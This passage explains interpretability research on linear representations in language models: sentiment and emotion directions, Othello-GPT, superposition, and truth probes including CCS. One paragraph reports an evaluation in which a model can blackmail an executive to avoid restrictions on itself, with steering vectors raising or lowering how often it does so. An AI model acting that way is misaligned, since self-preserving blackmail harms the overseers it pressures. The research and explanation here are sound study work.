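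To find out whether the models use the direction, Tigges and colleagues took pairs of texts with opposite sentiment and swapped only the value along it:

h′ = h + [ŵ·(h_other − h)] ŵ

Here h_other is the hidden state at the same position in the other text, and ŵ again has length 1. If ŵ is (1,0), h is (4,2) and h_other is (2,5), the result is (2,2). This method inserts a value that the model produced for a real text, so it is less likely than steering, which adds an arbitrary amount, to push the hidden state far outside its normal range.

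The table compares how accurately sentiment can be classified from each direction with how often a swap reversed the model's answer. The first column gives accuracy in GPT-2 small on ordinary web text, as judged by GPT-4, for tokens with extreme values along the direction. The other two columns are for Pythia-1.4B, at whichever layer worked best.

| Direction | Sentiment read correctly, web text | Answers reversed, template reviews | Answers reversed, treebank |
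|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | 78% | 72.7% | 14.8% |
| PCA | 81% | 72.7% | 12.3% |
| Difference of means | 80% | 81.8% | 17.4% |
| Logistic regression | 89% | 86.4% | 16.8% |
| DAS | 86% | 100% | 53.5% |
| Random | – | 0% | 0.6% |

On the template reviews, every method found a direction that the model uses. On real phrases from film reviews, the probe's direction reversed only about one answer in six, though it classified sentiment best. The DAS direction, learned from the same few templates, reversed over half. Tigges and colleagues warn that DAS can overfit and may push hidden states out of their normal range, so its advantage doesn't prove it found the direction the model uses.

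They also tried swapping values along two or three directions at once. This worked slightly better on the templates but worse on the treebank. On the treebank, the effect on the gap between the model's scores for the two answers fell from 47% with one direction to 43% with two and 36% with three. If the model spread sentiment over several directions that work across many kinds of text, one would expect the extra directions to help on the treebank too.

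The deletion test used treebank sentences that contained a comma and that Pythia-2.8B had classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%, and guessing would give 50%. Deleting the DAS direction from every token at every layer reduced accuracy to 62%, while deleting random directions lowered it by less than 1%. The model therefore relies heavily on this direction, but it still performs better than chance without it.

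### Sentiment collects at commas

When Tigges and colleagues removed the sentiment direction only at the commas, accuracy still fell to 82%. A comma has no sentiment of its own, so the model must have stored sentiment from earlier words there.

The researchers attribute nearly half of the direction's effect to the commas, because accuracy fell by 18 points when they deleted the direction only at commas and by 38 points when they deleted it everywhere. The commas' share is only about a quarter if the effect is measured by the gap between the model's scores for "positive" and "negative", which shrank by 18% when they deleted the direction at commas and by 71% when they deleted it everywhere. Replacing the whole hidden state at every comma with that of an average comma reduced accuracy by 19 points, about the same as deleting only the direction there, so most of what the commas contributed to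 this task seems to lie along that direction.

A second experiment used short stories in which one character loves parties and another hates them. Both are invited to a gala, and Pythia-2.8B has to predict whether one of them feels "excited" or "nervous". Tigges and colleagues swapped the information that attention heads copy from the sentence about that character, while keeping the heads' attention on the same tokens as before. Swapping it at the whole phrase, including the commas, reduced the gap between the two answers by 75%. Swapping it only at the commas reduced the gap by 37%, and only at the words by 38%.

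In a version of the stories with full stops after the preferences, the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of the words before them. The ratio rose to 1.15 when 22 tokens of irrelevant text followed the preferences. These swaps replaced everything the heads copied, not just sentiment, so they locate the information but don't show that it lies along the sentiment direction.

The model stores some of a sentence's sentiment in the hidden states at the commas, so a researcher who probes only the hidden states at the adjectives will miss that part.

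### Emotions in a current model

A single axis from negative to positive can't separate sadness from anger. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for a separate direction for each of 171 emotion words in Claude Sonnet 4.5. This model is far more capable than GPT-2 or Pythia, but outsiders can't repeat the experiments on it because Anthropic, which made the model and employs the researchers, doesn't publish its weights.

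They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each emotion. For each story, they averaged the hidden states from the fiftieth token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. The vector for emotion e is

v_e = μ_e − (average of μ over all 171 emotions)

where μ_e is the mean for that emotion's stories. This is close to a difference of means, with the other emotions as the comparison class. Because the readings sometimes varied for reasons unrelated to emotion, they also removed the directions along which hidden states varied most on emotionally neutral text.

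The 171 vectors differed most along an axis from fear and panic to joy and optimism, which accounted for 26% of their variance. For the 45 emotions that also appear in a psychological study, positions on this axis correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant the emotions are. A second axis, with 15% of the variance, correlated at 0.66 with ratings of how intense they are. Stories about feelings, with no reviews among them, were therefore enough to produce something like a sentiment direction. Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this surprising and expect a simple word-embedding model to show a similar structure.

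The stronger evidence comes from steering. Researchers made the model choose between pairs of 64 activities, such as formatting tables or helping to defraud elderly people, and turned the choices into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. The activation of the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity correlated with that activity's rating at 0.71, and the activation of the "hostile" vector correlated with it at −0.74.

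They then added emotion vectors to the hidden states at half of the activities and repeated the choices. "Blissful" raised the ratings of those activities by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity rated 212 points above another is chosen about 77% of the time. Across 35 vectors, the effect of steering correlated at 0.85 with the original correlation between vector and rating, so the vectors that best predicted preferences also tended to change them most. But they added vectors half as long as a typical hidden state, across several layers, which is a large change.

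Much smaller changes affected more complex behaviour. In a test where the model can blackmail an executive to avoid restrictions on itself, adding the "desperate" vector at up to a tenth of the usual length made blackmail more common, and adding "calm" made it rarer. Sofroniew and colleagues ran this test on an earlier version of the model because the final version too often identified the scenario as a test. They stress that none of these results implies the model feels anything.

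They also trained a probe to test whether the model keeps a lasting record of a character's emotion, even while the character talks about something else. The probe, a logistic regression trained on invented dialogues, picked the right emotion out of 15 between 39% and 83% of the time on held-out dialogues, depending on the scenario, compared with 7% for guessing. But when they ran it on a large collection of ordinary documents, the highest-scoring passages had little discernible emotional content. They suspect that the probe had learned peculiarities of the invented dialogues.

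Other recent work also finds that emotion directions can affect output, though the resulting text is not always coherent. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), steering towards joy produced fluent, joyful text, but steering towards anger produced mostly garbled profanity. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) reports that emotion directions are spread redundantly over many neurons and layers, much as Donnelly and Roegiest found for sentiment in the review network.

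### Sentiment, approval, rating or the words to come?

What a direction represents depends partly on the examples used to find it. Gurnee and colleagues illustrate this with a probe for politicians, which may find a direction for people in general if the negative examples are random words, or for anything political if they are the names of people who aren't politicians. Similarly, favourable and hostile reviews differ in sentiment, but also in whether the author approves, the number of stars and the words likely to come next.

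The wording of the text so far is the easiest of these explanations to rule out, at least in later layers. Negation moves the same word to the other side of the sentiment direction. Sofroniew and colleagues also tested a message from a user who feels great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, changing only the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams. In late layers, the dangerous higher dose increased the activity of the "terrified" vector, even though the user's words were cheerful in both versions. Early layers showed no clear difference.

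Star ratings are harder to separate from sentiment in the 2017 network because it learned only from product reviews, and the IMDB labels come from reviewers' scores. Still, its hidden state doesn't behave like a rating of the whole review. When Donnelly and Roegiest added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every treebank sentence, the accuracy of the probe on all units fell from 92% to 52%, though one extra word would hardly change a reviewer's rating. On the much longer IMDB reviews, adding one word made little difference, but adding ten reduced accuracy to 50%. A literal star rating is an unlikely explanation for the later models, since the direction that Tigges and colleagues found also picks out positive and negative words in ordinary web text, and the emotion vectors came from stories.

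A more serious alternative is that the direction reflects the words to come. All of these models learned by predicting text, and Tigges and colleagues judged their swaps by whether the model went on to write a positive or a negative word. The results at commas rule out the simplest version, in which the direction only predicts the next word, because the word after a comma usually has no particular sentiment. But the direction could still reflect the tone of later text.

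The emotion vectors fit that description quite well. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the vectors' activity during the model's reply correlated at 0.87 with their activity at the colon just before it, but at only 0.59 with their activity at the end of the user's message. They conclude that the vectors represent whichever emotion matters for the current or upcoming text, rather than a character's lasting state. On this view, sentiment and upcoming words aren't competing explanations, because a model that predicts the tone of the next sentence has to represent that tone.

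None of these experiments cleanly separates approval from pleasant feeling. In the film template, a reviewer who praises the film always enjoys it too. In Claude, the vectors for pleasant emotions are also associated with activities the model prefers. Reviews that praise a tragedy for being unbearably sad could help separate the two, because a direction for approval should place them on the positive side, while a direction for pleasant feeling should not.

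## Which other meanings are linearly readable, and why would any be?

*Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) tested whether linear probes could recover quantities such as latitude and year from Llama-2 and Pythia models. These quantities can take many values, unlike the sentiment of a review, which is either favourable or hostile. To store latitude along a direction, a model has to put thousands of places in the right order along it.

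### Places and dates

They collected six sets of names and headlines: about 40,000 places worldwide; 30,000 places in the United States; 20,000 places in New York City; 38,000 historical figures with their year of death; 31,000 songs, films and books with their release dates; and 28,000 newspaper headlines with their publication dates. They probed the hidden state at the last token of each name or headline.

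On held-out names, the probes on the largest Llama-2 model scored well above Garg's spelling floors for every set except New York. Scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. A small neural network scored only slightly higher than the linear probe on world places (an R² of 0.93 versus 0.91) and slightly lower on New York.

A high R² doesn't require the model to store latitude, though. Suppose it stores only which country a place is in, with a separate direction for each country. A probe can then assign a weight of 62 to the Norway direction, 46 to France and 0 to Kenya. It will score well by predicting each country's typical latitude for every town there, but the latitudes are stored only in the probe's weights.

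To test for this, Gurnee and Tegmark left whole countries out of the training data, and likewise whole states, boroughs, centuries, decades and years. A probe that had merely learned a number for each country would have none for the missing one. They measured error as the share of names whose predictions fell closer to the true position than the prediction for the right name did, so 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. For the largest model the errors were:

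| Data | What they left out | Error with it in training | Error with it left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | a country | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| US places | a state | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York places | a borough | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | a century | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films, books | a decade | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| Headlines | a year | 0.182 | 0.200 |

When a country was left out of their training data, the probes tended to put it in the right direction from the others but not in the right spot. Gurnee and Tegmark take this as weak evidence that the model has coordinates of its own, which the probe learns to convert into latitude and longitude. They admit that a hierarchy of regions could produce the same result, since a probe that has learned a position for "Africa" will put a missing African country roughly where it belongs. The dates are harder to explain this way,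 because leaving out a whole century made almost no difference.

They also looked for signs that the model uses these directions, and found individual neurons whose weights resembled the probes'. In the smallest Llama-2 model, they held one such neuron at different values while the model completed prompts ending "was written in 19". This changed the predicted decade for a song, a film and a book. The test used only three prompts, but it gives some evidence about what affects the model's output, which a probe's R² cannot provide.

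### The Othello board

Othello-GPT is the best-known case of a linear probe failing and then succeeding on the same network. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained this eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its top prediction was illegal 93% of the time before training and 0.01% after. When they chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data, the error rate was still only 0.02%, so the network hadn't just memorised games.

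Li and colleagues then trained probes to label each square black, white or empty. The best linear probe got 20.4% of squares wrong, not far below the 26.7% for an untrained network. A non-linear probe got only 1.7% wrong, but more than 25% on the untrained network. They concluded that if the network represented the board, it did not do so in a simple linear form.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, changed only the probe's labels, from a disc's colour to whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. With the new labels, the best linear probe classified 99.6% of squares correctly, up from 75%.

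This happens for the same reason that a linear probe can't detect whether two yes-or-no facts agree. Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is.

| Whose disc | Who moves | m | t | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mover's | Black | 1 | 1 | black |
| mover's | White | 1 | −1 | white |
| opponent's | Black | −1 | 1 | white |
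| opponent's | White | −1 | −1 | black |

The disc is white when exactly one of two statements is true: that it belongs to the mover, and that Black is about to move. Logicians call this an exclusive-or. Suppose the hidden state stores m and t along two directions and nothing else about colour. A linear probe then computes

a·m + b·t + k

and has to give a positive score to black discs and a negative one to white discs. The scores for the two black rows are a + b + k and −a − b + k, which add up to 2k, so k must be positive. The scores for the two white rows are a − b + k and −a + b + k, which also add up to 2k, so k must be negative. No choice of a, b and k can do both. A non-linear probe can multiply m by t and gets the colour straight away.

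This also explains the 75%. About 53% of squares in Li and colleagues' data are empty, and they are empty under either set of labels. A probe that recognised all the empty squares and guessed the colour of every disc would be right on about 76% of squares.

The network was not explicitly trained to represent discs by player, but doing so makes sense because the rules treat Black and White alike. If the network tracks which discs belong to the mover and which to the opponent, it needs only one rule for legal moves, instead of the two it would need if it tracked colours. Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads that attend only to the mover's earlier moves, or only to the opponent's.

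To check that the network uses these directions, they took a square the opponent held, added its "mine" direction to the hidden states, and compared the predicted moves with those legal on the altered board. The average number of wrong moves fell from 2.72 without the edit to 0.10, about as low as Li and colleagues got with a more complicated edit based on their non-linear probe. The network also has other ways to find legal moves. In the second half of games, it often arrived at the right moves in an earlier layer than the one where a probe could read the whole board.

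*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) also found that the board is linearly readable with player labels, even in a single-layer network. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) trained models from seven families, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, on Othello moves and reported further evidence that they learn the board's layout.

A linear probe can fail because the researcher chose the wrong labels, and the failure alone doesn't show which labels would have worked. But if researchers may keep changing the labels, whether a representation is linear starts to look like a matter of description. Nanda and colleagues imagine a neuron that stores the square of the distance between two objects, as a network computing gravity might. The neuron represents distance non-linearly and squared distance linearly, and both descriptions are correct.

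### The linear representation hypothesis

Results like these led researchers to the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models represent concepts as directions in the space of hidden states. As *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) sets out, Park, Choe and Veitch distinguished three versions of it in 2023. They are easiest to state for the last layer. Write λ(x) for the final hidden state after text x and γ(y) for the vector that the output layer holds for word y. The model then gives each word a probability proportional to

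exp(λ(x)·γ(y))

The subspace version concerns pairs of words that differ only in the concept. For gender, γ(queen) − γ(king) and γ(woman) − γ(man) should point along the same line. In the measurement version, a linear probe can read the concept from the hidden state. In the intervention version, adding a fixed vector to the hidden state changes the concept and nothing else. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) defines "nothing else" as leaving the probability of every unrelated attribute unchanged.

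At the output, the first version implies the second. Dividing the probability of "queen" by that of "king" and taking the logarithm gives

log [P(queen | x) / P(king | x)] = λ(x)·(γ(queen) − γ(king))

The right-hand side is a weighted sum of the entries of the hidden state, which is what a linear probe computes. If all the pairs share a direction, the same weights can be used to read gender for all of them. Relating the direction used to read a concept to the vector added to change it requires choosing an inner product, which the model's output does not determine.

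*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) adopts a distinction between a weak form of the hypothesis, in which models encode some concepts linearly, and a strong form, in which they encode all concepts linearly. The sentiment and Othello board results are enough to establish the weak form, but no number of successful probes could establish the strong one. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same.

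### Why would a model store anything linearly?

The equation for "queen" and "king" shows one reason some meanings are linearly readable. The output layer can only take weighted sums of the final hidden state, so any information that makes one word likelier than another must be in a form that a weighted sum can pick up. Training adjusts the earlier layers to produce that form. This explains much about the last layer, but it doesn't directly explain linear readability at layer 15, or of properties that don't affect the prediction of the next word.

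*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) instead explains linearity as a result of training. It assumes that hidden yes-or-no concepts generate the text, and argues that linear representations result from matching the true log-odds of the next word, combined with the kind of solution gradient descent tends to find.

In February 2026, Saurez, Lee and Har argued in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that the architecture makes linear structure necessary. They note that attention heads, like the output layer, multiply the hidden state by a matrix. If a head or the output layer computes w·h, two hidden states h that differ only at right angles to w give the same result. Any information about a feature that reaches the result must therefore lie along w, which is the same in every context because the model's weights don't change.

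The proof works, but "necessity" is a strong word for it. The theorem covers only features that Saurez and colleagues call communicable, which by their definition a linear readout can already recover in every context, so it amounts to restating that definition. The theorem can't be used to predict that Othello-GPT would linearly encode whether a disc is the current player's or the opponent's, rather than the disc's colour. A model's MLPs can also use information that no linear reader could recover, since they can combine m and t into a colour as easily as a non-linear probe can.

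Their experiment is more informative than the theorem. They trained a two-layer transformer to divide numbers modulo 97 (arithmetic that wraps round at 97, as hours do at 12), and replaced the linear output layer with a small neural network. The model reached about 95% accuracy, but a linear probe on the same hidden states reached only about 20%. On some training runs the model did arrange the numbers in a circle, a solution known from earlier work on such tasks, and the linear probe succeeded on those runs. A non-linear output layer evidently permits codes at that point in the network that a linear one would have ruled out. This supports the first explanation, about the output layer, but doesn't explain the middle layers of an ordinary model.

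Saurez and colleagues also report that the vector for a word such as "France" resembles those for indirect descriptions such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". In Llama 3 8B, the word's vector was closer to those for descriptions of its own class than to those for other classes in 86% to 98% of attention heads, depending on the topic. This fits the idea of one direction per concept, though being closer than the alternatives is a fairly weak test.

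Training therefore has a reason to favour linear codes, but whether models always use them is an empirical question.

### Days on a circle

A single direction can't represent the cycle of the days of the week. Sunday is as close to Monday as Monday is to Tuesday, and no arrangement along a line keeps all consecutive days equally close. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days in order around a circle, and do the same with the months.

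A feature is irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into parts that vary independently or parts that never occur together. Location, for example, could split into latitude and longitude, which vary independently. Dog breeds split into parts that never occur together, since a dog has only one breed. A circle doesn't split in either way, because a point's horizontal position narrows down its vertical position without fully determining it.

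They looked for such features with sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few learned directions. They grouped similar directions and tested each group for irreducibility. Of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, those for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on this test.

Engels and colleagues then gave larger models problems such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B solved 31 of 49 such problems with days and 125 of 144 with months; Llama 3 8B solved 29 and 143. To read the circle, they fitted a probe with two outputs,

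cos(2πα/7) and sin(2πα/7)

where α is the number of the day. They replaced the day's position on the circle with that of another day and set the rest of the hidden state to its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer towards the new day almost as much as replacing the whole hidden state did. The models therefore use the circle for this task. GPT-2 has the circle as well, but solved only 8 of the 49 problems.

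A linear probe's score also depends on how the labels are expressed as numbers. If the hidden states for the days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle and the days are numbered from 0 to 6, a linear probe for the day's number gets an R² of only 0.66, even though the hidden state identifies every day exactly. Two linear probes, one for the cosine of the day's angle and one for the sine, each get an R² of 1. Longitude has the same problem on a smaller scale. Fiji and Samoa are about ten degrees apart, but their longitudes are roughly 178 and −172.

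Two linear probes recover the circle completely, so the circle counts against the claim that every feature is a single direction, but not against linearity in a broader sense. Engels and colleagues make the same point. They also found few other interpretable features of this kind, and can't tell whether few exist or their method missed them. The shape is also disputed. They note that the days vary in their distance from the centre too, which makes the whole more like a cone. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026), which revisits the weekdays in three open models, rejects the ring in its title.

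### Codes that no direction can read

Csordás and colleagues provide a stronger counterexample. They trained recurrent GRU networks to repeat sequences of up to nine random tokens, drawn from a set of 30. The network has to hold the whole sequence in one hidden state before it starts to answer. Giving each token in each position its own direction would take 270 directions, but the smaller networks had hidden states of only 48 or 64 entries.

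The small networks used size instead. Each token has one direction, whatever its position, and the network adds later tokens at smaller and smaller scales. With made-up scales, the sequence B, A, C would become

h = 1·e(B) + 0.1·e(A) + 0.01·e(C)

where e(B) is the direction for B. The largest term gives the first token. Once the network has produced B, it receives B as its next input and removes that term, which leaves A as the largest. Csordás and colleagues call these onion representations because the network peels off one layer at a time.

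A linear probe can't detect whether A came second. The reading along A's direction is 1 if A came first, 0.1 if it came second and 0.01 if it came third, so no single cut-off separates the middle value from the other two. When Csordás and colleagues trained probes to read the whole sequence at once from networks whose hidden states had 64 entries, both the linear probe and a small neural network failed. Only probes that removed the tokens one by one succeeded.

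They also tried to replace tokens in the stored sequence. The table shows how often the network then repeated the altered sequence correctly, depending on which code they assumed:

| Entries in hidden state | A subspace for each position | A subspace for each pair of neighbours | Onion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
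| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The onion edit also works on the large networks, which have linear codes, so its success alone doesn't prove that a network uses an onion code. For the smallest networks, the evidence is that the onion edit works and the linear edits fail. Csordás and colleagues did not test transformers, and an onion code suits only tasks that retrieve items in a fixed order. Their result refutes the strong form of the hypothesis for neural networks in general, but leaves open whether language models do anything similar.

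### More features than dimensions

A model with 4,096 entries per hidden state probably needs to represent far more than 4,096 features. It can do so through superposition, in which each feature still has a direction but the directions overlap. This works when only a few features are active at once.

Three features fit into two dimensions if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−½, √3/2), v₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

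The hidden state is z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + z₃v₃, where z₁, z₂ and z₃ are the strengths of the features. In this example, each active feature has strength 1. If only the first is active, reading along the three directions gives 1, −½ and −½. The negative values are interference, and a cut-off at zero removes them. If the first two are active, the readings are ½, ½ and −1, so the cut-off still works. If all three are active, the vectors cancel and the hidden state is (0,0), the same as when none are active.

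*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that small networks can learn to represent more features than they have dimensions. The rarer the features were, the more of them the networks stored, often as directions arranged in regular shapes such as pentagons and tetrahedrons. The paper warns that this geometry may be partly specific to the toy networks.

### Why a probe can fail on new combinations

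Under superposition, a model can encode a feature linearly even when no linear probe can recover it. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* that researchers often confuse linear encoding with linear recoverability.

When the three features vary in strength, a linear probe can't always tell whether the first is present. Suppose the first feature has strength 1. If the second is also active, with strength 4, the hidden state is about (−1, 3.46). If the third is active instead, with strength 4, the hidden state is about (−1, −3.46). The midpoint of these two states is (−1, 0), which is also the hidden state when the second and third features each have strength 1 and the first is absent. No straight line can put two points on one side and their midpoint on the other, so no linear probe can classify all three cases correctly.

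As long as no more than two features are active, every hidden state lies in one of three wedges between neighbouring directions. The features that produced it can still be identified from its wedge, but finding the wedge requires a non-linear operation.

A researcher might not notice the problem. Barin-Pacela and colleagues consider training data in which the first feature occurs only with the second, and the second also occurs with the third. The first and third never occur together. In the two-dimensional example, the line through v₂ separates the two kinds of training example perfectly, and a probe that uses it gives a score proportional to

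z₁ − z₃

The probe is always right on held-out examples of the same two kinds. On the new combination of the first and third features, it detects the first only when the first is stronger. If the two strengths have the same distribution, it will miss the first feature half the time.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues compare known bounds on the number of dimensions needed to recover a million features, of which 100 are active at once. Non-linear recovery needs about 920 dimensions and linear recovery about 20,000. A common hidden size, 4,096, falls between the two. These numbers are rough because the formulas contain unknown constants, which the calculation in effect sets to one.

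They favour sparse coding instead, which runs a new search for each hidden state to find the few features that best explain it. In simulations, they could supply the true feature directions, which nobody can do for a real model, and sparse coding then recovered new combinations almost perfectly. It did not do so with directions learned by sparse autoencoders, because many of those directions were substantially wrong.

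On Pythia-70M, a very small model, sparse coding with learned directions beat probing the raw hidden states. On the larger Gemma-2-2B, sparse coding beat sparse autoencoders on all eight data sets. But linear probes remain hard to replace. Barin-Pacela and colleagues cite earlier tests in which linear probes outperformed sparse autoencoders on unfamiliar data, where the geometry implies that the probes can fail.

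## How were truth directions found?

Whether a statement is true depends on the world as well as on its wording, so a model's hidden states can encode truth only if the model draws on what it learned in training. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, give a reason to expect that they do. A claim that the sun orbits the Earth is often followed by a correction, while a statement that the Earth orbits the sun is more likely to be followed by a discussion of the other planets. A model can therefore predict later words better if its hidden states distinguish true statements from false ones.

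This doesn't stop the model from writing falsehoods, because it produces one word at a time and can't revise earlier ones. After "Pluto is the smallest", few true endings are left. GPT-4 continued with "dwarf planet in our solar system", although Pluto is the second largest.

### A classifier for six topics

Azaria and Mitchell collected 6,084 statements, about half of them true. For five topics, they took facts from tables and made false statements by inserting a value from another row, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". For the sixth topic, ChatGPT wrote general scientific facts and their opposites, and two people checked them.

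They ran the statements through Meta's OPT-6.7B and Llama-2-7B, and trained a classifier on the hidden state at the last word. The classifier always learned from five topics and faced the sixth as a test. The first two rows show each model's best layer of the five they tried:

| Classifier reads | Cities | Inventions | Elements | Animals | Companies | Facts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
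| Llama-2-7B, layer 16 | 92% | 89% | 69% | 78% | 87% | 83% | 83% |
| OPT-6.7B, layer 20 | 81% | 73% | 62% | 61% | 81% | 68% | 71% |
| BERT | 54% | 55% | 56% | 52% | 55% | 53% | 54% |

The BERT row comes from the same kind of classifier, so the wording alone seems to reveal little that carries over from one topic to another. The probability a model gives a sentence is also a poor guide to whether it is true. OPT-6.7B gave "The Earth is flat" about 18,000 times the probability of "The world is round and rotates", partly because the first sentence is shorter and more common. The classifier gave the first sentence a 3% chance of being true and the second 62%.

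The classifier in this work was a neural network with three hidden layers and about 1.1 million weights, though researchers often cite the work as a result about linear probes, and Marks and Tegmark list it under logistic regression. The classifier's accuracy shows that the hidden states contain information about truth, but not that a hyperplane can separate true statements from false ones.

Azaria and Mitchell shuffled the labels to check whether the network was simply memorising its training examples. Its accuracy on those examples was 62.5% with shuffled labels, compared with 86.4% with the real ones. This is some evidence against memorisation, but they trained for only five passes over the data, and a network of that size could probably memorise about 5,000 random labels with longer training.

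The classifier did worse on 245 statements generated by OPT-6.7B. Its best accuracy was 64%, or 71% after Azaria and Mitchell used some of these statements to choose a better cut-off. They suggest that freely generated sentences are less clearly true or false than sentences built from a template. *Hiding in the Hidden States* reports that another group later reproduced the main results closely. However, Levinstein and Herrmann found that the classifiers fail on statements containing "not".

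### Searching for truth without labels

Azaria and Mitchell needed statements already labeled as true or false. Nobody can provide reliable labels for questions that are still unanswered, and where people are wrong, a probe trained on their labels may learn to predict what people believe. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a linear probe without any labels.

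Contrast-consistent search starts from yes-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?". It turns each question into two texts, x⁺ ending with the answer "Yes" and x⁻ ending with "No". One text is true and the other false, but the method doesn't need labels showing which.

The model reads both texts, and the researcher stores a hidden state for each. The most obvious difference between the two states is that one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove this difference, CCS subtracts the average of all the "Yes" states from each "Yes" state, and the average of all the "No" states from each "No" state. Here is one made-up pair with two entries per hidden state:

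| Text | Hidden state | Average for that answer | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| x⁺ ("Yes") | (6.1, 3.2) | (6, 1) | (0.1, 2.2) |
| x⁻ ("No") | (1.8, −0.4) | (2, 1) | (−0.2, −1.4) |

Next, an ordinary linear probe p = σ(w·h + b) turns each normalised state into a probability that the text is true. Training looks for the w and b with the lowest average loss over all pairs, where the loss for one pair is

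[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe could achieve this by always giving 0.5, so the second term penalises a pair unless at least one of its probabilities is close to zero.

With w = (0,1) and b = 0, the probe gives p(x⁺) = σ(2.2) = 0.90 and p(x⁻) = σ(−1.4) = 0.20. The loss is (0.90 − 0.80)² + 0.20² = 0.05, compared with 0.25 for a probe that outputs 0.5 for both inputs. CCS answers the question by averaging p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻). The average is 0.85, so the answer is yes.

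The example also shows why the subtraction matters. On the original hidden states, a probe with w = (1,0) and b = −4 would give 0.89 and 0.10, for a loss of only 0.01. But this probe detects only the word at the end, so it would give about the same values for every question and answer yes to all of them.

The loss separates one side from the other but doesn't determine which side is true. If the probe had given 0.20 to x⁺ and 0.90 to x⁻, the loss would again be 0.05, but the answer would be no. Burns and colleagues scored each probe with both possible labelings of the sides and kept the higher accuracy. This uses the test labels, but only to make one yes-or-no choice per test set. They also describe a way to make that choice without labels.

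"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested contrast-consistent search (CCS) on six language models and ten data sets, including film reviews, news topics and questions about short passages. One model was left out of the averages because its training had included most of these data sets. On the other five, CCS was 71.2% accurate, compared with 67.2% for reading the answer from the model's own output probabilities and 83.7% for logistic regression with labels. CCS was also less sensitive to the wording of the prompt than the model's own answers were, with a standard deviation in accuracy of 3.2 points across wordings, compared with 6.1.

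Burns and colleagues also tested whether CCS still works when the model's answers are wrong. They put wrongly answered questions in front of each prompt, hoping the models would imitate them. Most models were hardly affected, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on its hidden states went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This evidence is limited because the models behaved similarly when the added answers were correct, so the unusual prompt, rather than the wrong answers, may have lowered UnifiedQA's accuracy. CCS also kept its accuracy only on states from the part of UnifiedQA that reads the question; on states from the part that writes the answer, its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%.

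### Many features satisfy the same loss

Burns and colleagues justified the CCS loss by saying that few features of a language model other than truth are likely to be consistent in this way. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy the loss perfectly, and they argue that CCS does not search for truth.

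A probe could answer questions based only on whether the question has an even number of letters. It would give p(x⁺) = 1 and p(x⁻) = 0 when the number is even, and the reverse when it is odd. In both cases the probabilities add up to 1 and the smaller one is 0, so the loss is zero.

Their second proof shows how to turn any trained probe into any other classifier without changing the loss. For each question where the two should disagree, it subtracts both of the probe's probabilities from 1. In the example, 0.90 and 0.20 become 0.10 and 0.80, which flips the answer but leaves the first term at 0.01. The second term changes because the original loss rewards probabilities near 0 but not near 1, so Farquhar and colleagues use a corrected version that treats the two alike.

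The proofs show only that such classifiers exist. A linear probe may be unable to express them, since the hidden states may not encode the number of letters in a usable form. Even if it can, training might not find them. So Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments, mainly on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind.

In the first experiment, the researchers added the word "Banana" to the end of half of the film-review prompts, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the rest. They used CCS and two other methods that need no labels, PCA and K-means, to identify the positive reviews. All three dropped to 50% accuracy on sentiment. PCA and K-means sorted the reviews by the added word instead, and so did many of the 50 CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights. A probe trained with labels did not have this problem.

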